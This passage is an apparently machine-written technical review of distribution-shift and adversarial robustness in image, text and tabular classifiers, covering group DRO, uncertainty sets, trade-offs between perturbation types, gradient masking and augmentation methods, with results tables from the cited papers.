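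The grass photos have no term in this objective. Their loss rises from 0.3 to 0.75 because grass breaks up the outlines the network now depends on. If the unlabelled photos had shown fog, which washes out colour but spares outlines, their loss might have been 0.7 − 0.4θ and would have fallen from 0.7 to 0.4. An unlabelled group's loss can also be independent of θ, and then it stays the same. The result depends on whether the features that help with the labelled group that training favours also help with the unlabelled group.

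### Groups named in advance

Group DRO works well on shifts within its uncertainty set. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets where a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct answer. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually go with contradiction. The table gives test accuracy on whichever group did worst.

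| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, standard settings | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 6.7 | 25.0 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |

The gains of 12 to 47 points over ordinary training at standard settings came with a drop of 1 to 4 points in average accuracy. They also depended on either stopping training early or strongly penalizing large weights in the network. Without either, both methods fit nearly every training example, so every group's training loss is close to zero and there is almost nothing left to reduce in the worst case. On CelebA, group DRO at standard settings correctly classified 100% of the worst group's training examples but 41.1% of its test examples. The guarantee can therefore be of little use even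 for a group inside the uncertainty set, because in practice training computes the worst case from a finite sample of that group.

### New hospitals, cameras and code

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. They distinguish subpopulation shift, where the test contains groups from the training data in new proportions, from domain generalization, where the test comes from places or sources absent from training. Only the former lies within group DRO's set. One of the ten datasets, CivilComments, is purely of that kind. The other nine involve new domains, in some cases combined with new proportions. Six of the ten show the pattern (the measures differ between rows, and higher is better):

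| Dataset | What changes in the test | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| iWildCam, animal photos | New cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1, images of cells | New laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, tumour slides | New hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| FMoW, satellite images | Later years, worst region | 32.3 | 30.8 |
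| Py150, code completion | New code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Group DRO scored below ordinary training on all nine datasets with new domains. Some of the differences, including those on Camelyon17 and FMoW, are within the spread between repeated runs, but those on iWildCam and RxRx1 are well outside it. When the groups are hospitals, group DRO concentrates on the training hospital with the highest loss, which may not resemble the test hospital. The new domains can be learned, since a network trained partly on data from the test batches reached 39.8 on RxRx1.

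Even on CivilComments, much of the 14-point gain may come from simple oversampling rather than the worst-case objective. Two other methods in the comparison scored 65.6 and 66.3 there, and Koh and colleagues attribute those methods' gains to an implementation that showed the networks more examples from the minority groups.

### When the labels miss the relevant feature

Even with group labels, a designer can choose the wrong uncertainty set. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) regrouped CelebA so that all 1,387 blond men shared a group with 48,749 dark-haired women. Group DRO gives each group a single weight, so it cannot emphasise the blond men without also emphasising 35 times as many dark-haired women, who strengthen the misleading link between hair colour and gender. Worst-group accuracy was 86.1% with the correct groups,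 42.9% with the altered groups and 40.1% with ordinary training.

That grouping was deliberately unfavorable, but a more natural one gave a similar result on a collection of tweets. The task was to detect abuse, and the misleading cue was the writer's dialect. Training with groups defined by both dialect and label gave 56.0% on the worst group, while using dialect alone gave 35.2%, about the same as the 34.3% from ordinary training.

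Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to enlarge the uncertainty set so that the weights of examples within each group can also vary. This raised worst-group accuracy to 82.9% on the regrouped faces and 48.4% on the tweets grouped by dialect. Average accuracy was about 6 to 7 points lower than with group DRO on the same groups.

### A group left out

Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that in any population divided into two or more groups, leaving at least one of the groups out of group DRO has one of two consequences. Either the model from ordinary training is already optimal for the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal group DRO model has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ordinarily trained model does.

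Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so any model with different group losses from the ordinarily trained model must have a higher loss on at least one group, or else its average would be lower. If group DRO with all the labels gives such a model, the proof removes from the objective a group on which that model has a higher loss. At least one optimal model for the remaining groups still has a higher loss on the removed group than the ordinarily trained model does. If group DRO with all the labels gives the same model as ordinary training, the proof instead removes the group with the lowest loss.

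This result is guaranteed for only one group, and the group used in the proof tends to be one that ordinary training serves well. It could even be the majority. The result therefore does not show that omission harms the vulnerable groups people usually worry about.

Gourabathina and colleagues built artificial data to show that the harm can be large. Two misleading features pointed one way in the labelled groups and the opposite way in the unlabelled one. Group DRO was 6 to 40 percentage points less accurate on the unlabelled group than ordinary training. But ordinary training used that group's examples and group DRO gave them zero weight, so the experiment mainly measures the accuracy lost by ignoring them. The largest gap, 85.1% for ordinary training against 44.8% for group DRO, came from a setting with a single labelled group. With only one group to weight, group DRO amounts to ordinary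 training on less data.

On real data, the same researchers found that incomplete labels often still helped. For CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they gave the training method only race labels or only gender labels and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of race and gender. Group DRO reached about 70%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. A method that only rebalanced the diagnoses, without group labels in training, reached about 71%, so the benefit probably came from correcting an imbalance in diagnoses that the labelled and unlabelled groups shared. On CivilComments, with one identity labelled at a time, group DRO scored 63 to 67% on whichever of all the identities had the lowest accuracy. Ordinary training scored 48.0% in that comparison but 63.2% in the paper's other comparisons, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

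### Shifts within groups, and a plainer rival

Konti and colleagues address the assumption that the make-up of each group stays fixed. They put a Wasserstein ball around every labelled group and take the worst case over both the groups and the balls:

min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g · sup over P ∈ 𝒫_g of E_P[L], where 𝒫_g = { P : W(P, P_g) ≤ ε_g }

They tested this on census records, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The six groups combined race with income, and the mix of education levels differed between training and test. Over ten trials, mean accuracy on the worst group was:

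- 8% for ordinary training
- 3% for a single Wasserstein ball around all the data
- 56% for group DRO
- 61% for the combined method

The single ball did worse than no robust training, which Konti and colleagues attribute to the majority groups dominating the pooled data. The difference between 56% and 61% is about as large as the variation between trials. However, when they varied the share of highly educated people in the test from 10% to 90%, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was only 40 to 45%, while the combined method stayed at 60 to 63%. Covering changes within groups evidently helped against a shift that the group labels did not describe. These scores are still modest, since random guessing would get 50% in every group.

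A larger comparison on similar tabular data raises doubts about whether the worst-case objective is needed. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) ran more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets. They compared several forms of DRO, all using neural networks, with models that combine many decision trees and minimise average loss. The tree models matched or beat DRO on worst-group accuracy, except on one dataset, where a DRO variant had a small and statistically insignificant lead. On three of the four largest datasets, one tree method, XGBoost, was significantly better than the DRO methods. For tabular data, the choice of model can evidently matter more than the choice of uncertainty set. The comparison cannot show whether DRO would improve tree models, because these forms of DRO require gradient-based training.

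### What a wider set costs

Defenders of DRO can reply that it doesn't guarantee protection against most of these failures. For example, a guarantee for four demographic groups doesn't extend to a new hospital. A designer who expects other shifts can widen the uncertainty set with a smaller α, a larger radius or more groups, and CVaR even covers unlabelled groups.

A wide uncertainty set can include distributions that will never occur, yet training minimises the loss on the worst distribution in the set. Researchers call this problem pessimism. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training examples have wrong labels, and CVaR with α = 0.1 puts all the weight on the 100 examples with the highest loss. A network that has learned the true rule has a high loss on exactly the 50 mislabelled examples, so they get half the weight, and the network can reduce the worst-case loss only by memorising their wrong labels.

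*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also cites a result by Hu and colleagues (2018) on divergence balls. If the loss counts mistakes, the worst case puts extra weight on all mistakes equally. The worst-case loss then depends only on the number of mistakes, so minimising it gives the same classifier as ordinary training.

The paper's own method limits how complicated the reweighting can be. It assumes that real groups differ in something simple, such as background or lighting, which a short description can pick out. A random scatter of mislabelled examples has no short description. In formal terms, the permitted weightings are averages over a distribution δ of weightings that stays close to a fixed prior π:

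𝒲(γ) = { E_δ[w] : KL(δ ‖ π) ≤ γ }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ is roughly the number of bits available to describe the weighting, hence "bitrate". In practice, a small second network sets the weights. It receives the main network's internal features and the correct label, and a penalty limits how much of this information it can use. The two networks train in turn, the small one to raise the weighted loss and the main one to lower it.

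The table shows worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. Group DRO is the only method here that uses group labels on the training examples.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 (97.1) | 46.9 (95.4) | 57.2 (92.3) |
| CVaR | 75.5 (96.3) | 64.7 (82.2) | 60.2 (92.3) |
| Bitrate-constrained | 86.3 (94.1) | 80.9 (86.7) | 68.7 (90.5) |
| Group DRO | 91.1 (93.2) | 88.4 (92.3) | 70.0 (88.5) |

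CVaR's pessimism lowered average accuracy most on CelebA, by 13 points, while raising worst-group accuracy by 18. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there by over 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 3. On the other two datasets, CVaR barely lowered average accuracy but did little for the worst group. The bitrate limit closed between two thirds and nine tenths of the gap between CVaR and group DRO. A simpler method, which retrains with extra weight on the examples a first network got wrong, did about equally well on clean data but much worse once the researchers added random label errors.

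The limit lowers pessimism by excluding complicated shifts, so it helps only if the real shift is simple. On Camelyon17's new hospital, the better of two versions scored 71.2% against 70.6% for ordinary training, a difference within measurement error. Neither version beat ordinary training on FMoW's worst region. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls designing practically meaningful uncertainty sets an open challenge. The basic difficulty with a new hospital remains under a simpler reweighting, because it can still only produce distributions made up of slides from the old hospitals.

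## Why does robustness stay close to the perturbations used in training?

Researchers have explained the weak transfer of robustness in three main ways. First, the training objective doesn't penalize failures on perturbations outside the chosen set. Second, an input feature that resists one type of perturbation may be easy to change with another. Third, adversarial training makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse patterns, which some perturbations damage heavily. These explanations can all be true at once, but they have different implications for whether better training could broaden the protection.

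### No penalty for failures outside the set

Networks learn whatever features predict the labels in their training data, including features that people would never use. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs from which they had removed everything except the finest detail. The remaining detail was nearly invisible to people, yet the networks classified about half of the pictures correctly. With the opposite filter, which left simple globs of colour, they still classified more than 30% correctly. A photograph evidently contains many clues to its label, and ordinary training does not favour the ones that survive perturbation.

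Adversarial training reduces a network's reliance only on clues that the training perturbations can destroy. Suppose a network recognises boats partly by fine ripples and partly by a blue background. Pixel noise can erase the ripples, so relying on them raises the worst-case loss, and training reduces their influence. If the training perturbations include no colour changes, relying on the blue background does not raise that loss. The network can keep using the background, or rely on it more to make up for the ripples, in which case a change of colour does more harm than before.

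Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, observed adversarial training remove fragile features from a toy network that compresses 100 numbers into 20 and then reconstructs them. Thirty of the numbers could be as large as 6, and the other 70 never exceeded 0.2. The attacks had an L2 size one tenth that of the average input vector, several times larger than any of the small numbers. At all four sparsity levels tested (how often the numbers are zero), the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 small numbers. At two of those levels, ordinary training dropped none. Elimadi used only one type of attack, so the experiment does not show what happens to features that fail under another.

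Some adversarial examples, which *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls "adversarial bugs", do not exploit useful but fragile features. Training does not penalize these bugs either if only perturbations outside S can reach them, so it does not push the model to correct them. Language models have similar gaps. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a model that withstands word substitutions can remain vulnerable to paraphrases or single-character changes.

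Adding the missing perturbation type to S works less well than one might expect, and the lack of a penalty cannot explain why.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tramèr and Boneh prove that two perturbation types can conflict even when training includes both. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

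x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), where η = α/√d

N(yη, 1) is a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, and α is a positive constant. If α = 2 and d = 10,000, then η = 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature then matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But for a positive example, the sum of all 10,000 weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 97.7% of the time.

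A classifier could therefore use either the strong feature or the sum. For a positive example whose strong feature is correct, the two respond to perturbations as follows:

| Perturbation | Strong feature | Average sum of weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 |
| L-infinity, size 0.04 | 0.96 | −200 |
| L1, size 2 | −1 if spent here | 198 if spent here |

A shift of 0.04 in every weak feature moves their sum by 400, which reverses it and cuts its accuracy from 97.7% to 2.3%. The same shift barely changes the strong feature. An L1 change of 2 flips the strong feature, but if the attacker applies it to the weak features instead, the sum is still right 97.6% of the time. The strong feature and the sum are therefore each robust to only one of these two types of perturbation.

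Theorem 1 shows that no classifier can combine the two. For any classifier, the average of its error rates under L-infinity perturbations of size 2η and L1 perturbations of size 2 is at least 1/2, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

1. Take a positive example and shift its weak features by −2η. Its strong feature still looks positive, but its weak features now look negative.
2. Take a negative example and flip its strong feature. Its strong feature now looks positive, and its weak features still look negative.
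3. The two results have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart, although their correct labels differ. The same holds with the labels exchanged.
4. Any accuracy that a classifier gains under one of these attacks it loses under the other, and the two accuracies add up to exactly 1.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a similar result for L-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts, in a version where the features form a grid and the strong feature is slightly noisy. Shifts of up to 3 pixels can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier that ignores all 49 avoids this problem but depends on the weak features, which L-infinity noise can reverse. With α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, while any single classifier has an average error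 of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

This is a very simple model of photographs. The weak features are independent of one another, and an attacker can reverse them without leaving any sign. Tramèr and Boneh say that distributions like this one are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Real L1 attacks also don't depend on flipping one strong feature. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, found that such attacks on ordinary image networks kept a median 97% of their success when the change to any single pixel value was capped at 32/255 or less.

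### Training on several types at once

Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real data contain the same conflict by training networks on several perturbation types at once. They attacked each training picture with every type, then either averaged the losses or used only the highest. Without a conflict, a jointly trained network could resist each type as well as a network trained on that type alone. Its accuracy against an attacker who picks the worst type for each picture could then be as high as the lowest accuracy among the single-type networks, each tested on its own type.

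| Data and perturbation types | Best joint network (%) | Possible without conflict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotations or shifts | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotations or shifts | 83.8 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, L-infinity, L1 and L2 | 52.4 | 71.8 |

Training on several types of perturbation usually raised error by 5 to 10 percentage points. The exception was MNIST with three norms, where accuracy fell to 49.9% or 52.4%, depending on the method used to combine the losses.

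The conflict on CIFAR-10 is far milder than the one in the theorem. Training against L1 attacks alone raised accuracy under L-infinity attacks from zero to 53.4%, which could not happen if the two kinds of robustness were mutually exclusive. In the best jointly trained network, 62.5% of pictures withstood L1 attacks and 61.1% withstood both types, so nearly every picture that withstood L1 attacks also withstood L-infinity attacks. Pictures seem to differ mostly in how easy they are to defend against either type.

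The joint networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so they had enough capacity to fit it. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised examples because training failed to find features robust to both types of perturbation. If so, more data might help, provided such features exist. Newer methods have raised the scores. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on the statistics of a network's weights to an existing joint method, and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the worst of L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks.

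### Gradient masking

Part of the MNIST failure has a different cause, gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop guiding attacks towards perturbations that would succeed. The network then looks more robust than it is.

Tramèr and Boneh traced the masking to the first layer of the network trained against L-infinity attacks of size 0.3. That layer had learned filters of the form

ReLU(a · (x − 0.3)), with a > 0,

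which output zero for any pixel x below 0.3. Most pixels in a picture of a digit are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attack can raise them only to 0.3. It therefore cannot activate the filters. An L1 or L2 attack can push a few pixels well past 0.3, but the filters' gradient at a black pixel is zero, so a gradient-based search gets no indication of which pixels to push.

The choice of attack made a very large difference to this network's apparent robustness:

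| Attack on the L-infinity network | Accuracy with gradients (%) | Accuracy without gradients (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L1, size 10 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| L2, size 2 | 78.1 | 14.0 |

Under the strongest combination of L2 attacks, the network scored 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an undefended network, and under L1 attacks it did no better than the undefended one. Tests with gradient-based attacks alone would have made robustness appear to transfer strongly from L-infinity to the other norms.

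Joint training had the same problem, because it also followed gradients to generate its L1 and L2 examples. The networks could lower their training loss by masking gradients instead of becoming robust. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on attacks that need no gradients, or extending methods that give provable guarantees to several types of perturbation. They expect the first to need a lot of computation and the second to guarantee less robustness than adversarial training achieves in tests. At least some of the 19-point shortfall therefore comes from the training method rather than the data.

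The thresholds can also make a network less accurate on noisy images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which also uses thresholds, on random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Noise of that strength lifts about one black pixel in six past the threshold. The network's accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for a network with ordinary training.

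### Combined perturbations

A network that withstands each of two perturbation types may still fail when an attacker mixes them. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker combine a fraction β of the usual maximum perturbation of one type with a fraction 1 − β of the other, for example half the usual noise plus half the usual rotation.

An attacker gains nothing by mixing two Lp perturbations against a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the features. Halving a perturbation halves its effect on the score, so a mixture does no more damage than the more harmful of the two alone.

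Rotations and shifts are different because a small one can do as much damage as a large one. Suppose the classifier gives the correct answer a margin of 1.1, and full-strength noise and the worst shift each reduce that margin by 1, so neither alone changes the answer. If the most damaging of the 49 positions is next to the strong feature's original position, the attacker can reach it with 2/49 of the shift budget and still use 47/49 of the noise budget. Together they reduce the margin by about 1.96, and the classifier gets the example wrong.

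With a non-linear classifier, mixtures of Lp perturbations can also be stronger. Return to the 10,000 weak features, with a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time, but lower the L-infinity limit to 0.03 and raise the L1 limit to 3. The following classifier withstands either type with an error of at most 35%:

f(x) = sign( 3 · sign(x₀) + 0.02 · Σ xᵢ )

For a positive example with a correct strong feature, the score averages 3 + 4 = 7. The L-infinity attack subtracts 6 from the second term, leaving an average of 1. The L1 attack turns the 3 into −3 and has little budget left for the weak features, so the average is again about 1.

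An attacker who uses two thirds of the L-infinity budget and one third of the L1 budget can shift every weak feature by 0.02 and the strong feature by 1. The strong feature then becomes zero and the weak ones average zero whatever the label, so the input contains no information about the label. No classifier can do better than guessing against this combined attack, although one exists that is robust to each attack separately.

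Tests on the jointly trained networks broadly matched the theory:

| Data and perturbation types | Worst single type (%) | Mixture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotations or shifts | 83.8 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotations or shifts | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |

The small drop in the last row is consistent with networks behaving almost linearly near the data. A list of the perturbation types a network withstands can badly overstate its safety against noise combined with rotation.

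### Fine detail and coarse patterns

The frequency account describes what networks use in place of the fragile features they give up. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. A gradual change in brightness from one side to the other has a low spatial frequency, and fine grain has a high one. Yin and colleagues argue that adversarial training, like training on random Gaussian noise, makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones.

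They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time, each with an L2 norm of 4, to CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Both kinds of robustness training sharply reduced errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. With stronger noise restricted to a narrow low-frequency band, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of either robustness-trained network.

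The same pattern appears with some familiar corruptions. Accuracies are percentages averaged over five severity levels, and the last column shows results for AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image transformations.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 93.7 | 87.3 | 96.9 |
| Speckle noise | 70.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 79.1 | 82.1 | 88.4 |
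| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 94.6 |

Noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it, so a network that ignores fine detail is more accurate on both. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the coarse patterns that such a network depends on. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports that, at the highest severity, adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under reduced contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in fog. Lower accuracy on uncorrupted images accounts for most of the loss at the mildest severity, but less than a third at the highest.

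Frequency alone does not predict every result. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mixture of frequencies as fog. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect this happened because photographs contain most of their variation at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore fine detail far more easily than coarse patterns.

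AutoAugment is evidence that the trade-off is avoidable. Its designers had tuned it for accuracy on ordinary pictures, and Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included both. Training with it still gave better results than ordinary training on 14 of the 15 corruptions, including fog. But these corruptions are random, which makes them much easier to resist than an attacker who searches for the worst case.

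### Which limits could better training remove?

A designer can add a missing penalty for any perturbation type they can name and search for, although some types will always be left out. Better attacks during training can, in principle, remove gradient masking. The frequency account predicts a bias that more varied training can reduce. Only a conflict like the one in Theorem 1 is permanent, because the proof covers every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it has.

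That proof requires two perturbed examples with different labels to become indistinguishable, but real perturbations often leave traces. On CIFAR-10, for instance, rotating or shifting a picture leaves black pixels at its edges. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a network could check for these pixels and pass each picture to a model specialized for that type of perturbation, which would give the best possible average over the two types. Their joint training fell about 4 points short of that average, so the shortfall in this case was a failure of training.

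Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, give a newer argument for conflict, this time between pixel noise and colour changes. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. A small L2 perturbation of size ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖, so robustness to noise calls for a short g. Suppose the task also requires g to have at least a certain strength C along some direction u, meaning g·u ≥ C. Let V be the set of directions in which small colour changes move the picture. The shortest possible gradients are then:

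- C / ‖u‖ with no further condition
- C / dist(u, V) if g must be completely insensitive to colour

Here dist(u, V) is the length of the part of u at right angles to V. If u has length 5, with a part of length 3 along V and a part of length 4 at right angles to it, then C = 20 gives a minimum of 4 without the colour condition and 5 with it, so ignoring colour raises the network's minimum sensitivity to pixel noise by 25%. The conflict disappears if colour is irrelevant to the task, because u then has no part along V. The result covers only very small perturbations and networks that are completely insensitive to colour, so it is only a weak guide to how large the trade-off must be in practice.

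The trade-off between robustness to different attacks can be large with current methods. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, one joint training method scored 25.5% against L-infinity attacks, matching a network trained only against those attacks, but 2.9% against a colour attack. Another scored 30.3% against the colour attack and 4.7% against L-infinity. Xie and colleagues' network predicts the type of attack from its frequencies and passes the picture through filters specific to that type. These separate pathways gave a better balance, with 37.4% against colour and 13.6% against L-infinity, but the L-infinity score was still about 12 points below that of the specialised network.

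Limited capacity may also contribute. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by slightly activating many others. In toy networks, more packing made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the packing. For a real image network, they had only indirect evidence that adversarial training has this effect, and they could not change the packing directly to test whether it causes vulnerability. If they are right, robustness uses up capacity, and a larger network could keep more features with less overlap. Some conflicts between perturbation types would then occur because the network is too small.

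A bound by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, suggests a more direct remedy. For two attacks with allowed sets C₁ and C₂, where the first causes the higher loss, they prove that with high probability:

loss₁ − loss₂ ≤ M · average over x of [ max over x′ ∈ C₁ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max over x′ ∈ C₂ of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D

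Here h(x) is the network's vector of output scores, M limits how fast the loss can change with those scores, and D accounts for the finite sample. If neither attack can move the outputs far, the network cannot be much worse against one than the other. Dai and colleagues therefore penalise how far attacks move the outputs during training. When they trained networks on L2, warping and colour attacks in sequence, the penalty raised accuracy against the worst of the three by 5.48 points. It also improved the networks' robustness to warping before they had trained on any warped images. The bound does not guarantee that improvement, because one of its two terms depends on the unseen attack and cannot be measured during training.

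## When does robustness spread to perturbations that were not trained on?

Some training methods protect networks against types of perturbation that were not used in training, and a few do so better than training on those types directly. This might happen because the new perturbation resembles the ones used in training, because the training was varied enough to generalize, or because the network is already insensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task. Biologists have also tested whether variety helps, by evolving bacteria in fluctuating conditions. Any of these three explanations could also account for why people cope with kinds of noise they have never seen.

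### Varied pictures, and more of them

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced, applies randomly chosen transformations to each training picture and blends the results. It uses no added noise or adversarial examples. The early version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* gives ImageNet-UA scores for AugMix, including mUAR, the average over six held-out attacks. It also gives scores for ResNeXt-101, a larger image network, with and without extra training on about a billion pictures.

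| Test | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, AugMix | ResNeXt-101, ordinary | ResNeXt-101, a billion pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (%) | 94.2 | 95.1 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| L1 | 20.1 | 34.3 | 20.7 | 28.3 |
| Elastic | 24.9 | 38.8 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| JPEG | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Fog | 15.8 | 28.6 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| Snow | 11.9 | 24.7 | 12.4 | 20.3 |
| Gabor | 4.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| mUAR | 13.2 | 23.2 | 13.4 | 19.0 |

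AugMix raised mUAR by 10 points, much less than the 36.7 points gained from L2 adversarial training. But AugMix slightly improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, which adversarial training lowers, and nearly doubled the score against fog, where L2 training brought no substantial gain. AugMix made no difference against JPEG, where L2 training helps a great deal.

Two narrower methods improved ResNet-50 less. Adding noise to small patches of each picture raised mUAR by 3.0 points, and rendering the pictures in other artistic styles raised it by 1.4. This comparison suggests that variety helps, though the methods also differ in other ways.

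The billion pictures, roughly a thousand times as many as usual, added about 5.5 points. The gains were largest against fog and snow, and the score for elastic warping barely rose. A collection of that size probably includes plenty of real fog and snow, so these two attacks may not have been entirely new to the network.

Training on one kind of distortion can also help against others. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) compared an L-infinity attack with six random distortions: elastic deformation, a wave-like warp, a large dot that hides part of the picture, Gaussian noise, blur and faded colour. They set each one's strength to lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Using five datasets, they then trained networks on clean pictures mixed with pictures altered by one kind of perturbation, and tested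 them on the other kinds.

Training on elastic deformation helped against every other perturbation except Gaussian noise and, on CIFAR-10, the wave. Training on the wave or the dot also protected against many other perturbations, while training on Gaussian noise protected least against the other random distortions. Elastic deformation and the wave look much alike, so the failure on CIFAR-10 suggests that visual similarity may not reliably predict whether protection will spread.

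Adversarial training made the random distortions more damaging, in some cases doubling the 10-point loss in accuracy. Part of the extra loss must come from adversarial training lowering accuracy on clean pictures, which it did on four of the five datasets. Training on any of the six distortions helped against the adversarial attack, and on two datasets it recovered the whole loss. But that attack was very weak. It lowered accuracy by only 10 points, whereas an L-infinity attack of size 4/255 leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 with no correct answers on ImageNet. The result therefore does not show that training on random distortions can replace adversarial training against stronger attacks.

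### Birdsong from new places

Adversarial training helped networks classify bird sounds despite natural changes in the recordings. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird, then tested them on continuous recordings from fixed field stations, where songs overlap and the equipment and background noise vary. The training perturbations were small changes to the spectrogram, a picture of how a sound's energy is spread over pitch and time.

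The score was average precision per species, where 1 is perfect. Across seven test sets, adversarial training raised the mean from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned prototypes. The prototype network gained most on a site with heavy background noise, from 0.25 to 0.32, and gained nothing on a site where it already scored 0.68. Gains tended to be larger where the recordings differed more from the training data, with rank correlations of 0.43 and 0.75 for two versions of the method. With only seven test sets, these correlations could be due to chance.

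The networks still had almost no robustness to strong attacks. Heinrich and colleagues trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, using a single-step search. With perturbations half that size, a ten-step attack, which finds more damaging ones, pushed every network's robustness score below 0.01, on a scale where 1 means no loss of performance. So the benefit on new recordings cannot have depended on strong resistance to the attack. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, and the ordinary networks used for comparison had none of its components. The gain may therefore come as much from the weight perturbations as from the altered spectrograms.

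### A threat model closer to human perception

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, kept adversarial training but changed the set of allowed perturbations. Their perceptual adversarial training allows any change that leaves a picture looking nearly the same, with a neural network as the judge of "nearly". The distance between two pictures comes from a measure called LPIPS, in four steps:

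1. Pass both pictures through an image network and record the activations in every layer.
2. Rescale the activations at each position so that they form a vector of length 1.
3. Adjust for the size of each layer and join everything into one long vector, φ(x).
4. Take the straight-line distance between the two vectors, d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The training objective is the usual one, except that S now contains every altered picture x′ with d(x′, x) ≤ ε.

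Moving a picture back to the nearest allowed point is hard when a network defines the boundary. The search instead maximises L − λ · max(0, d(x′, x) − ε), where the penalty is zero until the distance d(x′, x) exceeds the limit ε, then grows with the excess.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether LPIPS distance matches human judgement by showing people two pictures for a second each and asking whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at several strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference.

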